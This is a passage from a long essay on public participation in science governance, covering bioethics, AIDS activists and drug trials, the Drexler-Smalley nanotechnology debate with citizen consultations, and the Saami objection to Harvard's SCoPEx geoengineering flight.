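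Evans proposes that social scientists find out which values the public holds and that bioethicists work out what follows from them. He points out that nobody has established whether the public would choose the four principles, which is a fair challenge to a profession that claims to speak for common morality. But surveys would be a weak basis for policy on technologies that most respondents have barely heard of.

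### Whom bioethicists served and whom they left out

Critics also accuse bioethicists of capture, meaning that they came to serve the scientists they were supposed to question. In Evans's history, as Wolpe summarises it, theologians had alarmed the public about genetic engineering, and legislators were considering limits. Scientists responded that they only wanted to cure disease, and steered the debate away from legislation and into advisory commissions. Bioethicists on those commissions then helped the scientists reach their goals. *The History of Bioethics* cites a related criticism by the sociologist Charles Bosk, who asks how ethical experts turn public spectacles into "organizational routines".

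The national commission's record fits this charge poorly. It recommended tight limits on experiments on prisoners, whom drug companies had often used as subjects, and the department soon stopped funding most research on prisoners.

The charge is more plausible for bioethicists who work beside the researchers they advise. Before the gene therapy trial in which Jesse Gelsinger died, the University of Pennsylvania team had considered treating newborns with a fatal form of his disease. Arthur Caplan, who directed the university's bioethics centre, advised the researchers to use adults with milder disease, because he thought parents of dying babies could not consent freely. Sheryl Gay Stolberg reported this in the *New York Times Magazine* in 1999. The advice was reasonable, but Caplan and the researchers had the same employer, and the scientist who led the gene therapy programme had founded a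 company in the field. Wolpe also worked at Caplan's centre, which gives him an interest in the argument, though it doesn't make his reply to Evans wrong.

Disabled people have a different complaint. For decades, bioethicists discussed which disabled newborns doctors should treat and which fetuses parents might abort, usually without disabled people taking part. Adrienne Asch, a bioethicist who was blind, argued that her colleagues too readily blamed impairments for hardships caused by how others treated disabled people.

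In 2007 Seattle's children's hospital agreed to add a disability advocate to its ethics committee, about thirty years after ethicists began advising American hospitals. The change followed a dispute over a six-year-old girl with severe brain damage. Her parents wanted doctors to stop her growth with hormones and remove her womb, partly so that they could go on caring for her at home, and in 2004 the committee supported their request. Disability groups protested when the case became public, and a disability rights watchdog found that the hospital had broken state law by sterilising the girl without a court order.

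### AIDS activists learn the science

AIDS patients made themselves heard without being appointed by anyone. *AIDS and Objectivity*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that a senior American health official announced in September 1986 that the drug AZT held "great promise", and that the FDA approved it early the next year. Patients with few other options thought the agency was too slow and had no right to protect them from risks they wanted to take. Some joined "buyers clubs" that imported unproven drugs.

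The main study of what the activists did next is *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, by the sociologist Steven Epstein (1995). In October 1988 more than 1,000 people demonstrated at FDA headquarters. Eight days later the agency issued rules to speed up drugs for life-threatening diseases. A White House task force on deregulation had asked for such rules that summer, so the protest was not the only cause. But it helped ensure that officials listened to activists.

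The activists soon realised that faster approval was of little use if there were few drugs to approve. They turned to the NIH and its AIDS Clinical Trials Group, which ran the publicly funded trials. They held another large demonstration at the NIH in 1990, but they had to understand the trials before they could explain what was wrong with the entry rules.

Mark Harrington, of the New York branch of the protest group ACT UP, had studied German art and film and was writing scripts for a film company. He stayed up one night listing the scientific words he needed to know, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. Brenda Lein, in San Francisco, took home a foot-high stack of papers about one drug and understood none of it. After about ten readings, she decided that medicine was a subculture with its own lingo, like surfing. Both were acquiring what Collins and Evans would later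 call interactional expertise.

Researchers noticed the improvement. Douglas Richman, a virologist in the trials group, recalled that he would have punished a medical student for a lecture as inaccurate as Harrington's first one, but he came to regard Harrington as a sophisticated and important contributor. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute responsible for AIDS, said some activists had no idea what they were talking about and others were more brilliant than some of the scientists.

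The activists had unusual advantages. Most of the leaders were white, middle-class and well educated, and gay communities already had political organisations, money and many doctors. They also had leverage that a laboratory's neighbours lack, because drug trials need volunteers who will follow instructions, and researchers who ignored the activists risked losing their subjects.

By 1995 activists were full voting members of the NIH committees that oversaw the development of AIDS drugs. They also sat on ethics boards and took part in FDA advisory meetings.

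### The trial rules they changed

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign patients to a new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment. Many AIDS researchers wanted the patients to be as similar as possible, so that other differences between them would not affect the comparison. They excluded people whose test results fell outside a set range or who had taken certain other medicines. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, an authority on trials at Yale, had called this approach "fastidious" and contrasted it with a "pragmatic" approach, which accepts the variety of patients and treatments that doctors see in practice.

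Terry Sutton was an activist at risk of losing his sight to an infection common in people with AIDS. He could not join a trial of a drug that might save his sight because he had already taken another drug for the same condition. His roommate was putting off treatment to stay eligible for a better trial later. "You only get to be a pure subject once," Sutton told a newspaper in 1989, shortly before he died.

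Activists won broader entry criteria, a wider range of subjects and permission for patients to take other medicines during a trial. They had good scientific reasons for these demands. Under the strict rules, some patients lied to get into trials and others secretly took forbidden drugs, which made the data messy to a degree the researchers did not know. If patients could take other medicines openly, researchers could record them. Randomisation would also tend to spread those medicines evenly between the two groups, so they need not bias the result.

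Differences between patients add noise, so a trial with a more varied group may need to be larger to detect a modest benefit. Some activists understood this. In 1992 Rebecca Pringle Smith of ACT UP and several researchers, including the eminent statisticians Paul Meier and Richard Peto, published an article calling for "really large, simple" trials.

The activists made a moral argument for the same changes. Early trials had enrolled mainly middle-class white men, so doctors learned less from them about how a drug worked in women or in people who injected drugs. These groups also missed a chance at treatment. The Belmont Report had used justice mainly to protect vulnerable people from the burdens of research, but activists now invoked fairness to get them into trials. Epstein notes that African Americans, who remembered Tuskegee, might be less eager to volunteer.

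The researchers were right about some things, including placebos. In 1988 AIDS activists wrote that it was unethical to give a placebo to any group of seriously ill people. By 1994 nearly all the treatment activists accepted placebos where no effective therapy existed, because a comparison is often the only way to find out that a drug is useless. The activists succeeded partly because they took a side in an argument that specialists were already having. Cancer researchers had already adopted many of the changes the activists wanted, and statisticians who had moved from cancer to AIDS knew this.

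### Trained activists and everyone else

As the leading activists learned more, they grew apart from the people they spoke for. Epstein borrows a description of ACT UP in New York as split between "lay expert" and "lay lay" members. Michelle Roland, a San Francisco activist who later went to medical school, concluded that she had never represented people with AIDS, only activists. A gay researcher asked what right the activists had to represent the gay community when he belonged to it too.

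ACT UP groups split in several cities. Members disagreed about whether to meet with officials at all, and some resented that white men had easier access. The NIH required the activists on its trial committees to represent all the communities affected by HIV, but gay men still dominated.

Some activists also suspected that the insiders had sold out. Epstein found little or no evidence of this, but many insiders did have more faith in controlled trials than when they started. They had some reason to change their minds, as the placebo question shows. The change still meant that patients who wanted a drug immediately were represented by people who wanted better data first.

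Other patients copied the methods. A breast cancer activist asked the staff of the newsletter *AIDS Treatment News* how the government approves drugs. In 1991 more than 180 groups formed a National Breast Cancer Coalition. In 1992 patient groups got the organisers of a Lyme disease conference to restore several rejected talks. A member of the programme committee was "damn annoyed" and said that nonscience had no place at a scientific meeting. His worry was legitimate, since a group can apply pressure without learning any science.

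### Second thoughts about faster approval

In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval. A company could sell a drug for a serious disease once trials had shown that the drug changed a surrogate measure, such as the number of immune cells in the blood, that was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company then had to run further trials to find out whether the drug actually benefited patients.

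The Concorde trial of AZT soon showed why that second step mattered. It followed more than 1,700 people in Britain, Ireland and France who had HIV but no symptoms. Results first announced in 1993 showed that those who took AZT at once had higher counts of immune cells, but after three years they had survived no better than those who waited. In 1994 Harrington's new organisation, the Treatment Action Group, infuriated other activists by urging the FDA not to approve a drug called saquinavir until a large trial had tested it.

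The FDA approved saquinavir in December 1995 and several similar drugs soon after. Doctors used them in combinations that worked far better than AZT alone, and the American death rate from AIDS fell by nearly half between 1996 and 1997. A long delay would probably have led to many more deaths. But the Treatment Action Group could not have known this in 1994, and after the Concorde trial it had good reason to be cautious.

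The results for other diseases are less encouraging. *Assessment of the Clinical Benefit of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Gyawali, Hey and Kesselheim, 2019) examined 93 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved in this way by 2017. Later trials had shown that 19 of these uses helped patients live longer. Some of the rest may also have helped, because some trials were unfinished and others measured something else, such as how long a tumour took to grow.

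In 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug from Biogen, because it cleared protein deposits from the brain. Ten of the agency's eleven outside advisers had voted that the main trial was not adequate evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The Alzheimer's Association, a patient group that had received some money from Biogen, had campaigned for approval. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it was abandoning the drug.

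## Nanotechnology: one critic excluded, the public consulted

AIDS activists won a hearing by learning the researchers' science. Eric Drexler, the American engineer who made nanotechnology famous, already had technical training, but he lost influence as the field grew. The scientists who adopted the word "nanotechnology" defined it so that it no longer depended on his ideas. During the same years, organisers in Britain, the United States and France were asking ordinary people what they wanted from nanotechnology, though many had never heard of it.

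### From founder to outsider

Drexler, nanotechnology's keenest promoter and its first well-known critic, introduced it to the wider public in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined "molecular assemblers", tiny machines that would build things by moving reactive molecules into exact positions. Assemblers might repair cells and make almost any product without pollution. They might also copy themselves, and if they escaped control, they could consume the living world and leave only "gray goo". Drexler thought the technology was inevitable, so he wanted society to work out the rules before it arrived.

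*Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (Granqvist and Laurila, 2011) traces Drexler's rise and fall using newsletters, congressional hearings, press reports and interviews. In 1986 Drexler and his wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute to tell the public about the benefits and risks of nanotechnology. In 1992 he testified at a congressional hearing led by Al Gore. For most of the 1990s, newspapers used "nanotechnology" mainly in his sense. Most scientists who had heard of his ideas thought they were science fiction.

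They liked the word, though. In 1987 Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which was offering money for research, defined nanotechnology as making and measuring things between 0.1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) in size. This definition covered a great deal of the chemistry, physics and electronics that people were already doing, and they could accept it without believing in assemblers. Foresight complained in its newsletter in 1990 about this "broader, British meaning". The US government chose a similar range, roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, for the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the research programme it launched in 2000.

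This was boundary work, but it had a respectable reason, since a funding agency needs a definition that fits experiments people can do. The scientists' use of Drexler's promises was less respectable. Granqvist and Laurila find that in the late 1990s, when scientists wanted political support for the new programme, they blurred science and fiction themselves. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University in Houston, told Congress in 1999 that "a golden new era" was about to begin. Smalley had shared a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. He had also given keynote talks at Foresight's conferences, and later said that reading *Engines of Creation* had started him on nanotechnology.

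Some of Drexler's supporters say that ordinary scientists stole his idea to get grants. Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, thinks this is too simple. In *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* (Jones, 2011), he points out that the fields that became nanotechnology existed before Drexler wrote about it and competed with each other for the name. But Jones thinks historians who leave Drexler out make a serious mistake. Drexler had a doctorate from MIT, but he had never joined any of the relevant scientific communities, and he had close links with enthusiasts for freezing the dead. According to Jones, other scientists mostly did not examine the details of his technical work.

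### Could an assembler work?

Smalley was an exception. In September 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were impossible. Bueno, in *The Drexler-Smalley Debate on Nanotechnology*, sets out the argument, which began with arithmetic. Thirty grams of a product might contain about 6 × 10²³ atoms. One assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to make it, so assemblers would have to copy themselves. If each consisted of a billion atoms, it could make a copy in a second. After a minute there would be 2⁶⁰ of them, about a billion billion, and together they could turn out 50 kilograms a second. (The same sum explains why people worried about grey goo.)

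Smalley then gave two reasons why no such machine could work. To control a chemical reaction, an assembler would have to hold every atom involved, which would take many tiny fingers. The fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would often stick to the finger and not come off in the right place.

Drexler answered in an open letter in 2003. *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed it on 1 December with three further letters, in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Drexler wrote that he had never proposed fingers to handle single atoms. An assembler would bring whole molecules together, and their atoms would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbours. He compared assemblers to enzymes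 and ribosomes, which carry out chemical reactions in living cells without fingers.

Smalley took up the comparison with enzymes, arguing that assemblers like enzymes would need water and could not make anything unstable in water. They could never make steel, copper or a silicon crystal. If they worked without water, they would need a kind of chemistry that had eluded scientists for centuries. Drexler replied that he had in mind a miniature factory with conveyors and positioning devices, not roaming robots. The machinery would keep molecules apart until they were supposed to react, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but usually the wrong one, because the intended reaction requires many atoms to move along one particular path at once. He suspected that very few reactions would work reliably in Drexler's factory.

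This last point was Smalley's best. Drexler needed a large set of dependable reactions, and he offered calculations and analogies instead of experiments. He suggested, but did not show, that groups of atoms fixed beside the reacting molecules could do the job that water does for an enzyme, so Bueno is a little unfair to say that he avoided the problem of water altogether.

Smalley claimed too much as well. The fingers were his own invention, and when Drexler disowned them, he replied that larger molecules would need even more fingers. He ended by treating Drexler's failure to supply a working design as a silent admission that the idea could not work, though an engineer can lack a finished design without conceding that one is impossible. Smalley had shown that Drexler's case was unproven, but not that assemblers are impossible.

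In his final letter, Smalley also accused Drexler of frightening children. He had recently spoken to about 700 school students near Houston and had read 30 of their essays on nanotechnology. Nearly half assumed that self-copying robots were possible, and most were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he wrote. Needless fear does harm, and Smalley had some reason to think this fear was needless, but the children's fear was not evidence about the chemistry. Smalley also believed that talk of dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology, and he had spent a decade campaigning for a national research programme. Drexler replied that he had always argued for vigorous research because others might abuse the technology.

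The magazine's editors partly shaped how the dispute looked. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, argue that such magazines, which are close to the scientific journals but seek a wider readership, reduced complicated uncertainties to two opposed camps. The controversy attracted readers and, in their view, influenced policy and research agendas. The format fits their argument, since each man got two letters, Smalley had the last word, and Drexler could not answer the charge about children in the same pages. A chemist who thought that some of the reactions might work had no obvious side to take.

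Kaplan and Radin are right that more than scientific merit was at stake, since deciding what counts as nanotechnology also affected who got funding. But the exchange was printed too late to influence the main American law on nanotechnology, which Congress had finished debating in November.

### The study that Congress dropped

Drexler had twice asked in his letters for an independent scientific review of his ideas, and for a while he seemed likely to get one. In May 2003 the science committee of the House of Representatives approved the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*, a bill that ordered a study of "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's newer name for building with assemblers. The reviewers were to identify the main technical barriers and seek a consensus on whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. If it was, they were to estimate when it might be possible commercially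 and recommend a research agenda.

President Bush signed the final law, the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, on 3 December 2003. It instead ordered a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible. Manufacturers already relied on this process, in which molecules arrange themselves without anyone steering them into place, as water molecules do when they freeze into ice. A trade newsletter, reposted in the Foresight Institute's *TNT Weekly deletion of MNT study from nano bill is a farce*, compared the study to investigating whether a sharp knife can sharpen a stick.

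The newsletter's writers first assumed that politicians had muddled the two terms. According to The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, it was deliberate. An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association, had told a reporter that the group approached Senator John McCain's staff to have the original study removed. The group's president, Mark Modzelewski, ridiculed the idea of a plot and described those who believed in it as denizens of their mothers' basements. The Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* also quotes him as saying that legitimate scientists had no interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". Both accounts come from Drexler's sympathisers, but the insults are in Modzelewski's own words.

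Smalley and Modzelewski wanted much the same result. Smalley gave reasons that another chemist could check and that Drexler could try to answer, whereas no experiment could refute Modzelewski's claim that respectable people were not interested.

Companies had an understandable reason to object to the study. They were selling sunscreens and stain-resistant trousers, and public alarm about self-copying robots could have hurt them. A federal study might also have made assemblers seem credible when no laboratory result supported them. This argument is less convincing because Congress dropped only the question of whether anyone could build the machines. The next paragraph of the Act still ordered a study of whether the country needed standards for "self-replicating nanoscale machines".

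In 2006, the National Research Council reported on the question that Congress had asked. Its chapter *Molecular Self-Assembly* briefly answered that self-assembly was feasible and that manufacturers used it every day. The committee also explained that simple self-assembly would not be enough for complicated products because it cannot correct mistakes, so the risk of a fault grows with the number of parts. If one join in a thousand fails, an object with a thousand joins will be perfect only about 37% of the time, and an object with ten thousand almost never will be.

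The committee then considered Drexler's proposal anyway. It found that his arguments used accepted scientific knowledge, but that nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas in an experiment. It could not reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient the proposed factories might become, and it recommended funding experiments that could test the theory. It also contradicted Smalley's claim that enzymes can work only in water, noting that the protein complex that releases oxygen in photosynthesis does not operate in a watery environment.

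Drexler had waited twenty years for a considered official answer, and he got it because a committee went beyond its instructions. The answer treated him more fairly than Smalley had, but it did not vindicate him. His access to Congress had never given him power over what the programme would study.

### The ETC Group, the Prince and the two academies

Other critics cared much less about assemblers. The ETC Group, a small Canadian organisation that later campaigned against geoengineering, had spent years opposing corporate control of seeds. In January 2003 it published *The Big Down*, a report calling for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. The group's campaigners, who did not claim to be scientists in the field, argued that governments had no rules for these materials and that the public had no say in them.

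Prince Charles ordered several copies of the report, and that spring British newspapers reported that he was worried about grey goo. ETC Group protested in *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince* that only four of the report's 80 pages discussed molecular manufacturing. Other pages covered the effects of nanoparticles on health and the environment, jobs and national economies, and companies that might gain a monopoly over the technology. The group accused industry and some scientists of trying to marginalise the Prince by calling his fears imaginary. In July 2004 he wrote in a newspaper that he had never used the expression "grey goo" and did not believe that tiny robots would devour the planet.

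The confusion helped opponents of the moratorium, because grey goo was much easier to ridicule than a question about what nanoparticles do in the lungs. The headlines also helped the ETC Group, whose report on toxicity and monopolies would probably have reached far fewer people without them.

The British government did not impose a moratorium, but in June 2003 it asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate nanotechnology. *Moving engagement "upstream"?* (Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon, 2007) describes the year-long inquiry. Its working group included specialists in social science, ethics, consumer protection and the environment as well as scientists and engineers. The group took evidence from industry, regulators and civil society groups, and published it. The inquiry's remit clearly improved on Asilomar's by covering ethical and social questions as well as safety.

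The academies also commissioned a survey and two public workshops. Of about 1,000 people surveyed, 29% had heard of nanotechnology and 19% could offer some definition of it. Those who could define it were fairly positive. Workshop participants, who could listen to explanations and question a scientist, had more mixed views. They liked the possible benefits but worried about long-term risks and how anyone would control the technology. The two results are hard to compare, because the survey counted only the opinions of people who already knew something about nanotechnology. Still, they give officials a reason not to assume that people will become more enthusiastic as they learn more.

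Drexler's ideas were poorly received here too. One member of the working group, a nanoscientist, told Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon that he had hoped the report would remove the hype from the subject. He counted as hype both molecular manufacturing, which he called "purely science fiction", and the claims that nanotechnology would cure cancer.

The academies published 21 recommendations in July 2004. They wanted regulators to treat nanoparticles as new chemicals, even when the same substance was already sold in larger pieces, because materials can behave differently at very small sizes. They also wanted an independent scientific committee to assess nanoparticles before companies put them in consumer products, and they wanted factories and laboratories to avoid releasing them as far as possible until more was known. The ETC Group had not got its moratorium, but the academies now shared much of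 its concern about safety.

### Asking people before they have an opinion

The academies also called for public dialogue while nanotechnology was still young. Nanotechnology became the leading test of upstream engagement, which Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon define as discussion among affected people at an early stage of research, before significant applications or controversy. The idea responds to a dilemma that David Collingridge had described. While a technology is new, people can still change its direction but do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know, companies have built factories and governments have made commitments, so change is difficult.

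British officials had a more immediate motive. They had just been through the disputes over mad cow disease and genetically modified crops, and by the time *GM Nation?* was held, few participants had open minds. In its 2004 science strategy, the government said it wanted debate to take place upstream, rather than when technologies were ready to exploit but "may be held back by public scepticism". Officials who consult the public to prevent such delays may not welcome calls to slow or stop a technology.

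Scientists also had reasonable doubts about consulting the public on products that do not exist. People have no experience of such products, so they have to react to whatever future the organisers describe. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon warn that enthusiasm for engagement might lead officials, who used to complain that the public knew too little science, to start complaining that it takes too little part in discussions.

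The best-known British experiment was NanoJury UK, which met in Halifax, northern England, in the summer of 2005. A Cambridge University nanoscience centre, Greenpeace, *The Guardian* and a research centre at Newcastle University jointly sponsored it, so neither the scientists nor the campaigners could run it alone. About twenty local people met in the evenings over several weeks. They worked first on a local problem of their choice, then questioned expert witnesses about nanotechnology. The recommendations they announced that September included proper safety tests, labels in plain English, and public money for uses such as medicine and renewable energy.

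Almost nothing in government policy can be traced to the jury. No minister had commissioned it or promised to act on what it said. *Democratic technologies?* (Gavelin, Wilson and Doubleday, 2007) reviewed it along with five other British projects and found that organisers across these projects struggled to connect the discussions to anybody's decisions. It recommended that institutions reply formally within a reasonable time, saying what they would adopt, what they would not and why. The American commission on medical research had a right to such a reply thirty years earlier.

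The projects did affect some of the scientists who took part. Jones, who chaired the group behind the review, wrote in his foreword that the discussions had challenged "untested assumptions" among researchers, and that he and many others had found this very positive. He thought that research aimed at practical goals raises the obvious question of whose goals they are. Scientists who volunteer for such events are probably more open to that question than their colleagues, so his experience may not be typical.

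### Seventy-four Americans

In the same law that dropped Drexler's proposed study of assemblers, Congress made public discussion part of its nanotechnology programme. At a hearing in April 2003, according to the House Science Committee, the political scientist Langdon Winner proposed panels of citizens to study the issues. Peterson, of the Foresight Institute, also testified. The committee's bill of May 2003 did not provide for such panels, but the final Act, in December, required the programme to hold regular public discussions through "citizens' panels, consensus conferences, and educational events, as appropriate".

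The most ambitious result was the National Citizens' Technology Forum, which a research centre at Arizona State University organised in March 2008 with money from the National Science Foundation. It brought together 74 people at six sites, from New Hampshire to California, to discuss human enhancement, meaning the use of nanotechnology and related fields to improve the abilities of healthy people. They read a long background paper, met at their own site for an opening and a closing weekend, and questioned experts and each other online in between.

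Each site wrote its own report, and the reports had much in common. Participants wanted the government to pay for treating illness before improving healthy people. They doubted that existing regulation could cope, and they worried that only the rich would be able to afford enhancements. The forum showed that organisers could run a careful discussion across a large country, but the 74 participants were not a representative sample of its population because they had volunteered to give up two weekends and several evenings.

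It had no clear effect on federal policy. The Act required the programme's officials only to "take into consideration" what such panels recommended, and they did not have to publish a reply. Sarewitz, who worked at the same university, wrote in 2010 that the effort to study and discuss social effects was "minuscule" compared with the whole programme, though he welcomed it as a sign that policymakers knew they should not leave the public out. He had an interest in seeing more of this work because his university's centre depended on it, but he was right about the scale.

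### The French debate

The French government organised a much larger consultation, for which a national commission planned 17 public meetings around the country between October 2009 and February 2010. Activists disrupted the meetings with noise and heckling, and the organisers had to cancel or move several. Many of the opponents came from Grenoble, a centre of nanotechnology research, where they had been campaigning since the early 2000s. Their slogan was that to participate is to accept. They believed the government had already committed itself to nanotechnology, so the meetings could only help it win consent.

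Laurent (2017), in *Democratic Experiments*, describes what the debate had become by February 2010. He had to register online to attend a session on ethics, and was then told to go to a Paris underground station half an hour before it started. Someone there handed him a map. Security guards checked his identity at an unmarked door and sent him to a basement. The others in his discussion group were the president of the national commission, an official from the agriculture ministry, a representative of an environmental organisation that worked with industry, and someone from a consumer group. A television crew filmed them so that the organisers could show that a debate was taking place.

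Even these five people could not agree on what they were discussing. The consumer representative wanted manufacturers to tell shoppers about nanomaterials in food, and the ministry's official replied that food contained none. The group also discussed who was absent, including Vivagora, an association that wanted more democratic control of technology. Vivagora had supported the debate at first but objected to closed meetings.

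The activists had a serious argument, because the commission could ask people how France should develop nanotechnology but showed little sign of being able to stop the development. Jonathan King of Science for the People had given a similar reason for staying away from Asilomar in 1975. The activists in France went further by preventing other people from speaking and listening, although nobody had chosen them to decide for those people that the meeting was not worth having.

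In 2011, soon after the debate, France became the first country, Laurent notes, to require companies to declare substances "in a nanoparticulate state". Parliament had already set this declaration as a goal in August 2009, in the same law that called for the debate and two months before the first meeting. The idea therefore did not come from the meetings, though they may have helped to keep it on the agenda.

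### Why toxicity counted and ownership did not

The French register was one of several measures on the safety of nanoparticles. In 2009 the European Union passed a regulation requiring cosmetics companies to label such ingredients with the word "nano". Critics also asked who would own nanotechnology, who would lose work because of it and who would decide its purpose. Those questions led to research projects and discussion meetings, but to nothing as binding as a register or a labelling law.

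Governments found safety easier to address because they already had agencies responsible for it. A regulator of chemicals or cosmetics can ask for a test, set a limit and fine a company that ignores it. No comparable agency had the job of deciding in advance whether a set of patents would give one firm too much control. Competition authorities usually deal with existing markets, and in 2003 the nanotechnology market barely existed.

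Practitioners also had their own reasons to take toxicity seriously. Companies feared that one harmful product would discredit all the others, and scientists could win grants to study the problem with familiar methods. They had no such reasons to take up a dispute over ownership. Jones describes how universities had come to value patents and spin-off companies, so some of the researchers whom critics wanted to question stood to gain from the existing arrangements.

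The programmes' sponsors had an even stronger reason to avoid the subject. Congress told the American programme to secure the country's "global leadership" and to speed up private companies' use of the research. Officials could look for dangerous particles without questioning those instructions, but they could hardly ask whether private companies should own the results.

Governments sometimes took up a concern but spent little on it. Congress authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years, and less than $25 million of that was for the Environmental Protection Agency. In Britain the two academies had wanted the government to spend £5 million to £6 million a year on the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles. A 2007 review by the government's science advisers found that it had been spending about a tenth of that.

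Defenders of the consultations can argue that patents and industrial policy are matters for elected legislatures, and that twenty people in Halifax had no mandate to change them. This is a good argument against giving a citizens' jury the final decision. But American legislators had already had a chance to act. According to AIP's *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003), the House debated its bill for almost three hours in May 2003, and members talked mostly about the possible effects on society. AIP also reports that the only dissent came from members who wanted a formal mechanism for studying those effects. Congress responded by ordering more research and discussion, and the citizens who later took part could only send their advice back to officials who were free to ignore it.

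In 2008 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which funds much of British research in physics and engineering, gave the public some influence over the purposes of nanotechnology research. It was planning to fund nanotechnology for health care and held public workshops before choosing its priorities. Participants were keen on devices that would help people prevent illness or detect it early, and less keen on ones that would diagnose and treat a patient automatically from inside the body. The council took these preferences into account when it invited proposals. It could do so because it had consulted the public before making its decision, but the workshops did not change who would own any resulting inventions.

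## Solar geoengineering: objections from people who would be affected

Some critics of solar geoengineering argue that people who would bear the risk of a technology have the right to refuse it, whatever they know about the science. An Indigenous organisation made a version of this argument in 2021 against a Harvard balloon flight in northern Sweden, and the flight did not take place. Participants in Britain's nanotechnology workshops could tell a research council what they wanted, but nobody offered them the chance to refuse.

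### The right to refuse a risk

In medicine, a patient who knows no anatomy can refuse an operation, because the patient will have to live with the result. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, applies the same idea to land. Under Article 32, governments should seek an Indigenous people's free and informed consent before approving a project that affects its territory. The declaration is not a binding treaty, but campaigners and some researchers treat it as the standard to meet.

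Consent is harder to apply to solar geoengineering than to medicine. If one patient refuses an operation, others can still have it, but no country could keep its full sunlight while the rest of the world dimmed theirs. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, because one community's refusal would decide the matter for everyone, including people who have more to fear from heat than from the particles. But if no consent were required, a single government could choose the climate for the rest.

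People can also refuse for bad reasons. In 2024 Tennessee banned the release of substances into the air to affect temperature, weather or sunlight. Jinnah and Dove (2025), in *Solar radiation management*, a history of attempts to govern the field, say that this law and more than a dozen similar state bills appear to have been inspired by the "chemtrail" conspiracy theory, which holds that aircraft are already secretly spraying harmful chemicals. If the right to refuse does not depend on knowledge, Tennessee's refusal is as good as any other. In a better version of the claim, which takes the word "informed" seriously, affected people can object without first proving what they know, but researchers have to explain what they plan to do and correct mistakes about it.

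### The balloon flight from Kiruna

Harvard researchers first proposed the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, in 2014. David Keith and Frank Keutsch, who led it, wanted to send up a balloon, release a few kilograms of calcium carbonate (the main ingredient of chalk) and steer the balloon back through the plume to measure how the particles behaved. The results would have improved computer models of solar geoengineering. *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (Talati, 2025) says a typical plane flight releases more material than the experiment would have.

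In 2019 Harvard appointed an advisory committee, whose members included Talati, to give non-binding advice on whether the experiment should go ahead and on what conditions. DSG's *Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) Advisory Committee Final Report* lists what the members had to assess: the scientific value of the work, its risks, how well the team managed them, and whether and how to involve the public.

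The team then chose Sweden for its first flight. The Swedish Space Corporation, a state-owned company, was going to launch the balloon in June 2021 from its base near Kiruna, in the Arctic. The balloon would not have released anything. According to *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021), the researchers wanted to test whether the platform worked and could later carry equipment for releasing particles.

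Kiruna is in the homeland of the Saami, an Indigenous people who live in northern Norway, Sweden and Finland and on Russia's Kola peninsula. The committee's members disagreed about whether to consult them. Calma reports in *A controversial experiment to artificially cool Earth was canceled* that the majority decided the flight could go ahead if there were no significant environmental concerns.

The Saami Council, which represents Saami organisations in all four countries, heard about the flight that February from the Indigenous Environmental Network and the ETC Group, which had called for a moratorium on nanomaterials. On 24 February the Council and three Swedish environmental groups sent the committee an open letter, *SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation in Kiruna* (2021). They objected that the project had made an agreement with the space company without, as they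 understood it, talking to the Swedish government, Swedish researchers or the Saami. They also complained that Harvard had chosen the committee's members itself, and that almost all of them lived in the United States and none were from Sweden.

Five weeks later the Swedish Space Corporation cancelled the flight, according to The New York Times' *Test Flight for Sunlight-Blocking Research Is Canceled*. The advisory committee had also come to recommend this. Keith later conceded that if it was "Harvard against indigenous peoples, we can't proceed". *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023), a University of Bristol study that quotes him, describes this as effectively the veto that Indigenous peoples had sought for decades against mining and similar projects. The Council had no legal authority over the flight and relied on Harvard and the space company caring about their reputations, so it might not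 have stopped a firm that cared less.

The Council's part in ending the whole project is less clear. In June 2021 more than 30 Indigenous organisations joined it in asking Harvard to drop SCoPEx. The team suspended work in 2023, and in March 2024 Keutsch announced he was no longer pursuing the experiment. He said it was time to focus on other research, according to Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down*. A project leader told *Nature* that SCoPEx had struggled with media attention and with the committee's calls for broad public engagement.

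### What the Saami Council objected to

The Saami Council objected to the balloon flight because its purpose was to make a later release possible, and it wanted the committee to stop treating the flight "in isolation". Its letter listed the dangers it feared, including disrupted weather, threats to the food and water of billions of people, weapons, and "termination shock", the rapid warming that would follow if spraying suddenly stopped. The flight itself would release nothing and could cause none of these. Åsa Larsson Blind, the Council's vice-president, said its members had reacted "quite instinctively" to an idea that went against their belief that people should adapt to nature.

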